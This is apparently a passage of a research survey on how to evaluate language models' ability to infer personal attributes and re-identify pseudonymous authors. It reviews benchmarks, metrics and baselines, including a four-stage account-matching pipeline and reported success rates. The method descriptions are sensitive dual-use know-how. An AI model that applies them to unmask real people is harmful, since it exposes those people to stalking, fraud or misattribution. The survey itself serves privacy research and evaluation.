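Synthetic text gives the evaluator the most control. Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues (2024), in *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference*, used a language model to help write profiles of 300 invented people, then had models play these people in simulated Reddit threads. Human readers could tell the comments from real ones only 51.9% of the time, barely better than guessing. But models were about 10% less accurate at inferring attributes from these comments than from real ones in an earlier study, partly because real people sometimes state their age or location outright, which the researchers had told the simulated users not to do. The 18 models they tested ranked in the same order as on real comments, so such data seem better suited to comparing models than to estimating how exposed real people are.

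The profiles can also come from real records. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, drew profiles from a US national health survey and had a model play each person in a conversation about mental health. Using real conversations would have required collecting sensitive medical and demographic details from the participants. As a check, the researchers compared the synthetic conversations with real counselling transcripts and found a similar amount of disclosure overall.

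Testing whether a model can name people by searching the open web requires real people, because invented ones have no web pages to find. Wen and Li therefore generated 822 interviews about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. The generator took its facts from web pages that these people had linked to, so the clues were already online. A real interviewee may mention many things that no web page records, which would make them harder to find. The sample also leans towards public occupations. Journalists, filmmakers, company heads and founders, professors and actors make up 57% of it. Wen and Li warn against treating their results as a measure of the risk to the general population.

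Real anonymous records avoid these artificial features, but they are the hardest to score. Ko and colleagues did not know how many of the AOL users in their test were identifiable, so they could not calculate recall and reported the number of confirmed identifications instead of a success rate.

Precision is uncertain as well. Wen and Li also examined 1,250 real interviews about AI at work, which Anthropic had published after removing identifying details. They kept only the 43 matches in which the same person came up in at least three of four runs, with high confidence in at least two. Repetition removes random errors, but a mistake the model makes every time would still pass. Ko and colleagues had firmer evidence in one case. Their chat logs came from an internal group of at most twelve people, and they could compare the name their agent proposed with the group's membership.

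Lermen and colleagues are somewhat reassured that their methods worked across several kinds of test, but this is weaker evidence than it appears. Self-linked accounts and split histories probably both make the task easier, so getting similar results with both does not remove the bias.

### Consent, ethics review and unreleased data

Unless the people are wholly invented, these tests use data from people who posted, searched or gave interviews for other reasons. The risk to them depends on the data. If people have publicly linked their own accounts, a successful test only recovers that link. Lermen and colleagues did not run their system on truly pseudonymous Hacker News or Reddit accounts. Tests on real interviews or search logs may reveal something a person thought was hidden, and an error may attribute their words to a stranger.

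Evaluators could instead recruit volunteers who agree to have a model investigate their pseudonymous accounts. This would resolve the consent problem and provide the correct answers. But people with a lot to hide would be the least likely to take part, so the sample would have much the same bias as a sample of self-linked accounts.

In practice, researchers have relied on ethics boards. ETH Zurich's board approved the study by Lermen and colleagues. Ko and colleagues had approval for research on existing data, and Wen and Li's board classed their work as exempt, a US category for research that poses little risk. Lighter rules for existing data fit re-identification poorly because the harm comes from new analysis of that data.

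The researchers also limit what they publish. Ko and colleagues left out the evidence behind each identification because a reader could use it to identify the same person. Lermen and colleagues withheld their code because it would make attacks on other accounts trivial, and their data because they did not think real profiles should become research files, even if they are public now. Wen and Li told Anthropic about their results but released no identities, partly because a wrong match could implicate somebody unrelated. They also withheld the synthetic interviews and are designing a hosted service where other researchers could run tests under controlled access.

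Yukhymenko and colleagues point out that European data protection rules also make it difficult to publish real comments labelled with their authors' personal attributes. They could release their own dataset because the people in it are fictional.

If researchers withhold their data, outsiders cannot check the labels or repeat the experiment on a newer model. But publishing the data can spoil a test in which the model can search the web. When Wen and Li first ran a model on Anthropic's interviews, it gave a confident answer for 124 of them, and in 60 of those cases it had found the published dataset instead of a person. A model could find a published list of answers in the same way.

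### Combination gain

None of the four outcomes shows by itself that the model needed to combine details. A model might name the chemistry teacher from one careless post and ignore everything else. Combination gain measures this need as the share of test cases that a model solves from all the fragments together but not from any single fragment.

Suppose the model solves 52 of 100 cases when given the full set of fragments, and can also solve 20 of those 52 from a single fragment. The other 32 needed a combination of fragments, so the gain is 32%. With only 100 cases, the margin of error is about nine percentage points.

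Evaluators have to count the gain from combining fragments case by case. The model might also solve five other cases from one fragment but fail them with the full set, perhaps because the extra material misled it. Subtracting the totals would then give 27% (52 minus 25), which understates the gain.

Each single fragment needs as many attempts as the full set, because models' answers vary and extra guesses raise the score. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the model's first guess about an attribute was correct 76.5% of the time, but at least one of its three guesses was correct 94.3% of the time. Suppose one fragment contains everything useful, and the model has a one-in-three chance of solving the case on each try, with or without the other fragments. If the evaluator allows one try with that fragment and three with the full set, there is a 47% chance that the case will count as a gain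 from combining fragments, even though combining them added nothing. With three tries each, the chance falls to 21%. Requiring success in most of a larger number of runs would reduce it further.

Outcomes that are easy to guess cause the opposite error. If the model guesses at random whether the author is a man or a woman from each of five fragments, it will be right at least once 97% of the time. The evaluator would conclude that a single fragment was enough and miss a real gain from combining them. The measure therefore works best for outcomes with many possible answers, such as a name, or when the model must abstain if the evidence is too weak.

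Combination gain is only a proposed measure, but some benchmarks already use a similar idea to select test cases. Ko and colleagues discard any InferLink scenario whose task a model could complete from just one of the two tables. Qiao and colleagues include a case only if no single piece of information supports the sensitive conclusion but some set of two or more pieces does. Both teams check these conditions in advance, so a stronger model might still solve an approved case from one piece. Measuring the gain on the model under test would reveal this.

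Combination gain does not measure how many fragments a model needs. Qiao and colleagues control that number by building cases that require two, three, four or five fragments. For a case with five fragments, measuring combination gain takes six tests, one for the full set and one for each fragment, while finding the smallest sufficient set could take up to 31.

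## Measuring what a model infers about a person's attributes

Testing attribute inference takes less setup than testing the other three outcomes. The evaluator gives the model one author's text, asks for facts about the author and checks the answers, with no candidate pool and usually no search engine. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) introduced the version of this test that later studies have copied or adapted. In one example, a forum user complains about an intersection where they always get stuck waiting for a hook turn. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, placed the user in Melbourne because drivers there make hook turns.

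### The standard test

The evaluator first collects comments from individual authors. Staab and colleagues sampled 520 Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016, all from communities where people were likely to mention personal facts. Two of the researchers read the profiles and recorded what they could infer about eight attributes: age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, current location, place of birth and income. They rated each label from 1 to 5 on how certain they were and on how hard it was to infer.

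The model then receives the comments and a prompt that presents the task as a guessing game for an expert investigator. It must reason about each attribute and give its three best guesses in order. It picks from a list for sex, education, relationship status and income, and answers freely for the rest. Researchers still use this prompt, and *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) adapts it to test a defence.

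Scoring has to treat "Austin" and "Austin, Texas, US" as the same answer. A program compares each guess with the label, allowing small differences in spelling and ages within five years. If a free-text answer still doesn't match, GPT-4 checks whether it means the same thing as the label, and a person decides any remaining cases. An answer that is right but vaguer than the label, such as Ohio for Cleveland, goes into a separate "less precise" category and gets no credit in the main score.

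Staab and colleagues scored the models on the 1,066 labels that the readers had rated at least 3 for certainty. GPT-4's first guess was right for 85.5% of them, and one of its three guesses was right for 95.2%. Smaller models did worse. The 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 scored 51% on first guesses, and the 70-billion-parameter version 66%.

### The comparison with human readers

The two readers spent about 112 hours on the labels, which would cost roughly $2,250 at $20 an hour. GPT-4 processed the same profiles in 27.5 minutes for about $20. Staab and colleagues therefore estimate that the model is about 240 times faster and 100 times cheaper. The time saving depends partly on running eight requests at once, and the readers also had to rate certainty and difficulty. Neither point changes the conclusion much, because the model would still be far cheaper than the readers if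 the estimate were off by a factor of ten.

The claim that GPT-4 comes close to human accuracy is harder to assess, because the human readers' own labels were used as the correct answers. No other people were tested, so the human score is 100% by definition. The closest substitute for a human score comes from a cross-check on about a quarter of the dataset. Both readers were reasonably certain about 246 labels, and they agreed on 222 of them, or 90%. GPT-4's first guess matched 92.7% of those 222. The model therefore agreed with the readers about as often as they agreed with each other, although the readers had the advantage of seeing which community each comment came from and being able to use a search engine for the hardest cases.

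The 85.5% also excludes everything the readers could not work out. They labeled only 1,184 of the 4,160 possible facts (eight attributes for each of 520 people). GPT-4's first guess was correct for about 911 facts, fewer than two per profile. The test therefore measures how often a model recovers what a careful reader can, not how much a person's comments reveal about them. GPT-4 may also have been right about some of the unlabeled facts, but there were no answers to check its guesses against.

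### Synthetic authors and teams of agents

SynthPAI, the dataset of invented Reddit users that Yukhymenko and colleagues released, contains 7,823 comments in 103 threads. GPT-4 proposed labels for the comments, and people corrected them. The researchers kept a label for a user only if it matched the fact they had assigned to that user, which left 1,110 labels out of a possible 2,400.

The filter ensures that every answer is true and that a reader can work it out from the comments, which is impossible to guarantee with anonymous Reddit comments. It also removes every case in which the comments would lead a careful reader to the wrong answer. Real commenters joke, exaggerate and write about their partners' jobs, so a model that does well on SynthPAI may still make confident mistakes about them.

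*Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced the single prompt with AutoProfiler, a system of four agents. One plans the work, a second fetches posts in batches of ten, and a third extracts facts, each with a confidence rating and supporting evidence. The fourth merges the new facts into the profile and resolves contradictions. AutoProfiler has no fixed list of attributes, so it can also report a health problem or a family quarrel.

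The table compares the original result with GPT-5's scores on SynthPAI, first with the single prompt and then with AutoProfiler.

| Attribute | GPT-4 on real Reddit comments (Staab and colleagues) | GPT-5 on SynthPAI, single prompt (Du and colleagues) | GPT-5 on SynthPAI, AutoProfiler (Du and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% | 93.2% | 95.7% |
| Place of birth | 92.7% | 89.4% | 94.8% |
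| Relationship status | 91.5% | 81.5% | 92.5% |
| Location | 86.2% | 84.5% | 89.7% |
| Age | 78.3% | 71.9% | 84.8% |
| Occupation | 71.6% | 78.2% | 97.5% |
| Education | 67.8% | 75.2% | 83.5% |
| Income | 62.5% | 68.4% | 78.9% |

AutoProfiler beat the single prompt on every attribute, but another team that reran the comparison did not reproduce the advantage. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He et al., 2026) tested both methods on SynthPAI with GPT-4o and scored all the answers by the same rule. The single prompt scored 88.7% overall and AutoProfiler 88.3%. This rule was more lenient than the original one because it accepted a correct country when the label named a city. Scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even on the same dataset.

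Du and colleagues also ran AutoProfiler on 250 very active Reddit users and obtained an average of 86 attributes for each. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 1,000 attributes and accepted every one that the system had rated 4 or 5 for confidence. The system gave those ratings to about 98% of the attributes. The researchers had no independent record of these people's lives, so some inferences that looked sound to them may still be false. In a separate test on Twitter accounts, a profile cost 59 cents and took about 30 seconds, compared with roughly an hour for a person.

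### Tracing an inference to its sources

None of these scores measures combination gain, and some inferences don't require combining posts. For example, a single comment about a hook turn is enough to infer Melbourne. GraphProfiler, which Khan and colleagues built, comes closer to measuring the gain because it links each inference to the posts behind it. It stores every post separately, extracts people, places, habits and the relationships between them, and joins these into a graph. When it infers an attribute, it cites the parts of the graph it used, and the software traces those back to the original posts. This is partly meant to help people protect their privacy, since someone who knows which posts expose them could rewrite only those.

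On real Reddit histories from 208 users, GraphProfiler was right about age or sex 84.6% of the time. The single prompt did better, at 92.1%, although seven users had written too much for it to process. The posts that GraphProfiler cited made up a median of 2.6% of a user's history for age and 3.1% for sex.

Khan and colleagues tested whether the cited posts mattered. They took 30 users the system had been right about, deleted the cited posts and ran it again. It was still right in 73.3% of cases, compared with 88.3% after deleting the same number of posts at random. In a separate test, a model that saw only the cited posts got 51.9% right, compared with 7.5% for one that saw only random posts. The cited posts contain much of the evidence, but they are often neither necessary nor sufficient for a correct inference.

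Khan and colleagues attribute the inferences that survived the deletion to other posts that reveal the same fact, which is plausible for someone with hundreds of comments. But an inference would also have survived if the model had guessed "young man" because many Reddit users are young men. Only comparing the model's inferences with such a guess can distinguish the two explanations.

### Photographs and usernames

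Evaluators can also test what a model infers from a picture. In *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models*, Jay, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave general-purpose models single images from Google Street View and asked where each was taken. Many of the models had a median error below 300 kilometres without special training for the task.

In *Where or Who?* (November 2026), Jiang, Zhang and colleagues found a flaw in the standard benchmarks for working out where a photograph was taken. Specialised systems learn from a large set of reference photographs or search it for a match. In four of the five benchmarks the researchers examined, between 56% and 98% of the test images came from photographers who also had pictures in that set. A system could therefore recognise a photographer's camera and habits, and look up where that person usually takes pictures,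 without recognising the place.

The researchers rebuilt the reference sets for two benchmarks so that no photographer appeared in both the reference set and the test images. For comparison, they made reference sets of the same size by removing images at random. On a benchmark of street-level photographs, one leading system named the right country for 73.17% of images with the randomly reduced set and 46.55% with photographers separated. General-purpose models, which use no reference set, rose to first and second place on both benchmarks. The old rankings had understated the threat these models pose to location privacy relative to specialised systems.

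Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, gave models only a username on X (formerly Twitter) and let them browse the web. The researchers made 48 fake accounts, but X suspended 21 of them. They then used the accounts of 1,384 people who had stated their age, gender, class and politics in a 2018 survey. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored above 50% on all four attributes, and its o3 model did so on all but politics. The researchers call this well above chance because three of the questions had three or four possible answers.

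### What a majority guess would score

Chance is too easy a standard because a majority guess, which gives everyone the most common answer regardless of the text, can score far above it when one answer dominates. In the survey test, the "adult" age band ran from 25 to 64, and the median age in the original sample was 33. The researchers had also merged the lower-middle, middle and upper-middle classes into one category. Answering "adult" and "middle class" for everyone would probably have scored well above 50%.

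How well an 80% accuracy score reflects a model's ability to infer an attribute depends on how often always guessing the most common value would be correct. If the model's accuracy is $a$ and that guess's accuracy is $b$, the model reduces errors by a fraction $(a-b)/(1-b)$ relative to the guess.

| Score of a majority guess | Gain from a model that scores 80% | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|
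| 50% | 30 points | 60% |
| 70% | 10 points | 33% |
| 80% | None | 0% |
| 90% | A loss of 10 points | None; it makes twice as many errors |

Staab and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that steers a conversation to draw out personal facts from users played by another model. The chatbot inferred the user's sex correctly 67.9% of the time and their location 60.3% of the time. The location result is much stronger despite the lower score, because a random guess gets sex right half the time but almost never finds the right city.

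Staab and colleagues didn't report what score always guessing the most common answer would get on their Reddit profiles, so readers can't tell how much of the 97.8% accuracy for sex came from the text. They also tested GPT-4 on Twitter authors, half of them men and half women, where always guessing the same sex would score 50%. GPT-4 got 90.2% right, which shows that it can infer at least sex from text.

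### The imputation objection

Jayaraman and Evans (2022) made a more general version of this criticism in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* In statistics, imputation means filling a gap in a record based on what is typical of similar records. For example, a survey office missing someone's income may estimate it from their job and age, and people don't generally regard this as a leak from that person's file.

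Their experiments concerned a different kind of attack, in which someone tries to recover a missing field in people's records by querying a model trained on those records. On US census data, always guessing the most common race was right 78% of the time. Imputing race from the other fields was right 82% of the time, and the best attack was right 83% of the time. The other three attacks did worse than the majority guess. Access to the model therefore contributed almost nothing, although 83% accuracy can sound like a serious breach when reported without these baselines.

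A similar check would work for models that read text. Someone who knows only that a person posts in a forum for student nurses can make a fair guess at that person's age, sex and education. An evaluator could first give the model the forum's name and ask for its guesses, then add the person's comments and ask again. The improvement in accuracy would show how much the comments revealed beyond the forum's name.

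Jayaraman and Evans say that the objection does not make imputation harmless. An attacker who lacks good statistics about a population can still learn them from a model and apply them to a person. Language models make such statistics available to anyone. When Staab and colleagues gave GPT-4 a few census fields about a person, such as occupation and area, it predicted place of birth, income and sex almost as well as programs trained on about 100,000 records. A correct guess about someone's income may hurt them whether it came from their own words or from averages for their neighbourhood. The distinction matters most for deciding what a defence can achieve, because deleting comments does not prevent an inference that does not depend on them.

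Jayaraman and Evans also argue that average accuracy misses the people most at risk, who often have an uncommon value of the attribute. If 200 of 1,000 authors have a chronic illness, a model that labels everyone healthy is 80% accurate and exposes nobody. A model that correctly labels 120 of the ill authors but also labels 120 healthy authors as ill has the same accuracy. Half the people it labels as ill really are, compared with a fifth of all authors.

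They therefore measure precision among the records the attacker is most confident about. In Texas hospital data, where about 28% of patients were Hispanic, they counted how many of the attacker's top 100 candidates were in fact Hispanic. Imputation got 62% right when the attacker had 5,000 sample records to learn from, but only 24% with 50, which is no better than picking patients at random. An attack that used the trained model's internals got 50% right with the same 50 records, so here the model did leak useful information.

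Another solution is to test on equal numbers from each group, so that a model gains no advantage by guessing the majority group. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026) did this with names from voter files in two US states and reported up to 84.7% accuracy, against 68.2% for an older method based on surnames and neighbourhoods. But precision on a balanced sample does not carry over to the population. If a model is right about 80% of people both inside and outside a group, its precision for that group is 80% when the group makes up half the sample, but 17% when it makes up 5% of the population, because the people wrongly assigned to the group then far outnumber those correctly assigned to it.

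Even a score that subtracts the result of a majority guess can mislead. *Hidden Signals in Language* (Agarwalla and Sayer, 2026) trained simple classifiers on more than a million Reddit comments and reported their improvement over a majority guess in macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each group and then averages the groups. The improvement was 0.25 for sex and between 0.20 and 0.23 for four personality traits. With two groups of equal size, however, a majority guess has a macro F1 of 0.33 and a coin toss has 0.50. A coin toss therefore improves on the majority guess by 0.17, which makes the evidence for the personality traits weaker than it first appears.

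### Labels that are guesses

Most of these tests depend on labels that could be wrong. In the original study, readers inferred the Reddit users' ages and incomes without asking them. If the readers and GPT-4 both assumed that an engineer was a man, the test counted GPT-4's answer as correct. Du and colleagues had a similar problem with the celebrities in their Twitter data. They gave a separate copy of GPT-4 each person's real name and asked it whether the inferred attributes fitted the information it already had about that person.

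Self-reported labels are better evidence, but they contain errors too. Khan and colleagues, like Agarwalla and Sayer, took their Reddit labels from tags that people attach to their own usernames, and some people misstate their details or share an account. Survey answers also go out of date. Everyone who was between 19 and 24 in the 2018 survey had left that age band when Alizadeh and colleagues published in 2025.

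### Stereotyped answers

A stereotype can be statistically useful and still be wrong about many individuals. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026) studied 10,000 posts by 1,000 people whose characteristics were known from a survey. News and social issues were the topic of 15.3% of posts by people aged 18 to 24 and 48.7% of posts by those aged 65 and over. If the two groups posted equally often, guessing that a news post came from the older group would be right about three times in four, and all the errors would be about young people who post news.

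Ordinary tests include few people whose writing runs against the stereotype of their age, so they hide a model's errors on such writers. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) used texts of this kind whose writers' real ages were known. Six leading models misjudged the writers' ages, and the models' confidence was a poor indicator of whether they were right.

*DAIQ* (2025) gives models questions that contain no demographic clues and asks who wrote them, so the only correct response is to abstain. Any answer shows that the model is relying on an association rather than evidence. This is a useful addition to the standard test, which asks for three guesses about every attribute and so rewards a model for always answering.

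### Averages over easy and hard attributes

A single overall score depends heavily on the mix of attributes tested. In the original Reddit data, sex, location and relationship status account for 62% of the labels, and GPT-4 did well on all three. If each of the eight attributes counts equally, its score falls from 85.5% to 81%. Income, GPT-4's weakest attribute, had only 40 labels in the main test. GPT-4 got 25 of them right, with a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

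About 26% of the labels were rated at the lowest difficulty level, where the text more or less states the answer. In one published example, the writer mentions having finished a master's degree, so finding the answer takes reading comprehension rather than inference. Only 89 of the 1,184 labels were at the two hardest levels, where the readers could use a search engine, so the headline figure provides very little evidence about the inferences an author would be least likely to foresee.

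## Matching accounts within a known pool

Once someone has inferred an author's age, city and job, they can use those attributes to look for the author's other accounts. Lermen and colleagues measured how well language models do this in three tests on closed pools of about 10,000 to 89,000 accounts. These tests were separate from their trials with an agent that searched the web for names.

### Extract, search, reason and calibrate

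Lermen and colleagues divide the work into four stages. In the extract stage, a language model summarises what an account's posts reveal about its owner. In the search stage, software converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers designed so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers, and retrieves the candidates closest to the target. This takes little enough computation to run on tens of thousands of accounts, but the right account often ranks near the top rather than first.

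In the reason stage, a language model reads the shortlisted candidates and picks the most likely one. In two of the three tests, a more capable model then checked the chosen pair. The calibrate stage then gives each proposed match a confidence score, and the system reports only the matches that score above a threshold.

The Netflix algorithm had counterparts of only the search and calibrate stages, and it never took a second look at the runners-up.

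### Three datasets

In the first test, the researchers started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each owner's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News, as a stalker might. The search stage shortlisted 100 accounts for each person. For comparison, the researchers adapted the Netflix algorithm to 332 attributes, such as employers, cities, schools and programming languages, and gave rare attributes more weight. This is the "classical method" in the table below.

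The film test used 9,781 Reddit users who had posted both in the site's largest film community and in at least one of five smaller ones. A model turned their posts into lists of film titles, estimated ratings and dates, and the system had to match each user's list from the large community to their list from the smaller ones. The two lists shared an average of 2.5 films, and for 48% of users they shared only one.

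The third test split Reddit histories by time. The targets were the older halves of 5,000 users' histories, and the pool contained 10,000 newer halves, 5,000 of them from other people. Each half had at least 100 comments. Here the classical method compared only the communities users had posted in. The calibrate stage was a tournament in which a model repeatedly judged which of two proposed matches was more plausible. Fifteen rounds produced a ranking of all the matches.

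| Test | Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn to Hacker News | Classical | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| LinkedIn to Hacker News | Embedding search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| LinkedIn to Hacker News | All four stages | 54.2% | 45.1% |
| Reddit, split by time | Classical | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Reddit, split by time | Embedding search only | 38.3% | 16.0% |
| Reddit, split by time | All four stages | 67.3% | 38.4% |
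| Reddit film users | All four stages | 8.5% | 2.8% |

On the film data, the classical method found nobody at 99% precision, and embedding search alone did worse than the full method.

The reason stage made the most difference on Hacker News when the system had to be nearly certain. At 99% precision, raising the reasoning effort in the final check from low to high increased recall from 36.0% to 45.1%. At 90% precision it did not help, with recall at 55.0% for low effort and 54.2% for high effort. The extra effort seems to have helped the model judge which of its matches were correct more than it helped the system find new ones. Lermen and colleagues take the benefit of reasoning as some evidence that the models were not simply remembering the posts from training.

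The classical method scored so low partly because it had much less information. In the time-split test, it had the names of communities but none of the comments. On Hacker News, it ranked the right account first for 5.1% of people, but its scores gave almost no indication of which matches were correct. Lermen and colleagues say that both methods received the same titles, ratings and dates in the film test, but their illustration of the full method shows a model matching two users' remarks about an actor and a rooftop scene, which the classical method could not have used. These comparisons therefore mainly measure how much it helps to be able to read the text.

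### How a few errors change recall at 99% precision

Lermen and colleagues report two figures for the full method's recall at 99% precision on Hacker News. Recall was 45.1% in the main comparison of methods, and 33.0% with all 89,000 candidates in a separate run that varied the pool size. At 90% precision, recall was nearly the same in the two runs, at 54.2% and 55.2%.

The likely reason is that recall at 99% precision depends on very few errors. At that precision, a recall of 45.1% means 445 correct matches and at most four wrong ones, while 33.0% means 326 correct and at most three wrong. If one or two wrong matches receive very high confidence, the threshold has to rise above them, and more than a hundred correct matches can fall below it. The published margin of error for the 45.1%, about three percentage points either way, does not cover this because it treats the threshold as fixed.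 The two runs probably support no estimate more precise than "between a third and a half".

The researchers also knew the correct matches when they drew these curves, so they could see which threshold gave 99% precision. A real attacker would have to choose a threshold using other data and might make more errors than intended.

### How much people had posted

The film results vary greatly with the number of films that a user mentioned in both places.

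| Films in common | Users | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| 2 to 4 | 3,693 | 8.4% | 2.5% |
| 5 to 9 | 1,118 | 23.2% | 7.1% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% | 17.0% |

Users with at least five films in common made up 14% of the sample and about 45% of the correct matches at 90% precision. The overall recall of 8.5% therefore greatly understates the risk to frequent posters and overstates the risk to someone who mentioned one film.

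The correct matches in the four groups add up to the overall total, which suggests the researchers used one threshold for everyone. If so, the 90% precision holds only for the sample as a whole. Matches that rest on a single film may well be wrong more than 10% of the time.

### The Netflix ratings again

Ko and colleagues compared language models with the classical method on data that suited the classical method. They ran the experiment on three random samples of 1,000 subscribers each from the original Netflix release. For each target, they took two, four, six or eight ratings from the person's record, then added noise by moving half the ratings up or down by one star and shifting the dates by up to 21 days. The models, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, received plain instructions to compare films, ratings and dates. They could open files and run code but not search the web. The researchers ran the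 classical method with two settings for how far apart dates could be.

| Ratings known | Classical method | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56.0% to 60.2% | 79.2% | 53.3% |
| 4 | 90.5% to 91.8% | 94.8% | 97.3% |
| 6 | 96.7% to 97.1% | 97.4% | 93.1% |
| 8 | 98.3% to 98.8% | 99.0% | 97.3% |

GPT-5's advantage is large only with two ratings. With six or eight, it is smaller than the variation between samples. Claude 4.5 did worse than the classical method in three of the four rows, and with two ratings its score varied by about 19 points either way across the three samples. On tidy data, then, a general-purpose model does about as well as a specialised algorithm, and sometimes worse, but an attacker using one only has to describe the task.

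The pool was also about 480 times smaller than the full Netflix release. Two noisy ratings that fit only one person in a pool of a thousand may fit hundreds of people in the full release.

Ko and colleagues found that in the runs where Claude 4.5 failed or reported low confidence, it had often left several plausible candidates unresolved, while GPT-5 more consistently used weak clues, such as how close the dates were, to choose one. Their measure is the share of targets that a method matches correctly, so it counts unresolved cases and wrong matches as the same failure, even though only a wrong match harms a bystander. Claude 4.5's lower score with two ratings could therefore reflect weaker matching or more caution. The same is true of the classical method's score if that method abstained whenever no record stood out.

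### Why accuracy is not enough

The share of targets matched correctly doesn't measure how well a system separates its correct matches from its wrong ones. In Lermen and colleagues' time-split test, embedding search ranked the right account first for about 60% of targets, so someone who acted on every top result would be wrong about four times in ten. An attacker who wanted to be 99% sure of being right could match only 16.0% of the targets.

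The tournament in the same test separates the two abilities even more clearly. It ranks the proposed matches by plausibility without changing any of them, so accuracy stays the same, but recall at 99% precision rises from 20.3% to 38.4%. The attacker can then act with confidence on nearly twice as many people, a gain that accuracy alone would not show.

Accuracy is also misleading when few targets have a match, because a system that always abstains is then almost always right. Recall at a fixed high precision is zero for that system.

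Choosing what precision to require involves a judgement about the attacker. A lawyer who wants to name an anonymous critic in court may need 99%, while a fraudster sending personalised emails may be content with 50%, because a wrong guess has almost no consequences for the fraudster. Publishing the whole curve lets readers choose the point that fits the threat. However, if everyone in the test has a match, the curve leaves out the error of matching someone who has none.

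### Precision and the match prior

A system makes a mistake if it picks the wrong candidate when the target is in the pool, or if it picks anyone when the target is not in the pool. Lermen and colleagues show how precision depends on both kinds of mistake.

Suppose that $M$ targets have a match in the pool and $N$ do not. The match prior is then $\pi = M/(M+N)$. Three rates describe the system at a given threshold:

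- $t$, the true-match rate, is the share of the $M$ targets that it matches correctly. This is the same as recall.
- $w$, the wrong-match rate, is the share of the $M$ targets that it matches to the wrong candidate.
- $f$, the false-alarm rate, is the share of the $N$ targets for which it names anyone.

The system makes $tM$ correct matches and $wM + fN$ incorrect ones, so its precision is $tM/(tM + wM + fN)$. Dividing the top and bottom by $M+N$ gives

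$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + \pi w + (1-\pi) f}.$$

A hypothetical system has a true-match rate of 0.50, a wrong-match rate of 0.02 and a false-alarm rate of 0.01, and it receives 10,000 targets.

| Match prior | Correct matches | Wrong matches | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5,000 | 200 | 0 | 96% |
| 50% | 2,500 | 100 | 50 | 94% |
| 10% | 500 | 20 | 90 | 82% |
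| 1% | 50 | 2 | 99 | 33% |

Every row describes the same system, with recall fixed at 50%. About 96% of its answers are right when every target has a match, but two-thirds are wrong when only one target in 100 does. Almost all of those wrong answers are about people who were never in the pool. Getting back to 90% precision at that match prior, with the same recall, would require lowering the false-alarm rate from one in 100 to about one in 2,800.

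Every target in Lermen and colleagues' main results had a match, so their recall figures at 90% and 99% precision include no false alarms. The Hacker News and film tests had no targets without a match and so did not measure $f$, which means their precision at a lower match prior cannot be calculated.

For the time-split test, they added 5,000 targets who were not in the pool. They did not apply the formula to the full method, because its tournament ranks targets against one another and changing the mix of targets would change the ranking. For simpler versions of the method, they report that recall at 90% precision would still be at least 9% even if only one target in 10,000 had a match. They conclude that such attacks could find identifiable people even where such people are very rare.

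The test is too small to establish 90% precision at 9% recall and a match prior of one in 10,000. That precision requires a false-alarm rate of about one in a million. A single false alarm among the 5,000 targets would put the rate at one in 5,000 and reduce precision to about 4%, so the 9% must be the recall at a threshold high enough that none of them produced a false alarm. But zero false alarms in 5,000 is compatible with a true rate as high as about 0.06%, which would make precision 1.5%. The finding does show that some correct matches stand out above thousands of unmatched targets. It is unknown whether they stand out above millions, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that estimates at very low match priors vary a great deal.

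### Tests with people outside the pool

A more recent benchmark includes targets without a match from the start. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) studies people who talk to a chatbot through a proxy, a service that removes account details before passing their messages on. The company that runs the chatbot still sees the text. If some of these people used to have ordinary accounts, the company could try to match their anonymous conversations to the ones from those accounts.

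The researchers used real conversations from SWE-Chat, in which programmers work with coding agents, and WildChat, which covers general chatbot use. They treated the latest quarter of each dataset as anonymous and the earlier conversations as known, then matched the two with embeddings. They set the threshold so that the system wrongly accepted 10% of the users who were not in the pool. At that setting, it correctly identified 50% to 75% of about 30 known SWE-Chat users from at least one conversation, and up to about 10% of the 500 to 1,500 known WildChat users. Random guessing identified no more than 5% of the known users in SWE-Chat and 1% in WildChat.

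The formula uses those rates to calculate an upper limit on precision, the share of the system's names that are correct. If the system identifies 60% of known SWE-Chat users and half of all users are in the pool, at most 86% of the names it gives are correct. If one in ten users is in the pool, at most 40% are correct. For WildChat, the true-match and false-alarm rates are both about 10%, so precision cannot exceed the share of users who are in the pool. If half the users are in the pool, at least half the names are wrong. The precision figures are upper limits because the formula leaves out known users whom the system matches to the wrong person.

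Unlike Lermen and colleagues, Pham and colleagues found no benefit in early trials from having a language model reorder the candidates. One possible reason is that the conversations gave the model too little detail to reason about. The median conversation was 45 words long in WildChat and 58 in SWE-Chat, whereas each Reddit half contained at least 100 comments. In SWE-Chat, the embedding method's first choice was also usually right when the system was confident enough to answer, which left little for a language model to correct.

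### Who gets the wrong matches

Precision measures the share of matches that are correct, but not whether the wrong ones keep falling on the same people. Alipoormolabashi, Patel and Balasubramanian (2025), in *Quantifying Misattribution Unfairness in Authorship Attribution*, examined this with five embedding models and a pool of 111,396 Reddit authors. They ran 25,000 searches and counted how often each author appeared among the ten closest candidates. If the rankings were random, each author would appear two or three times on average.

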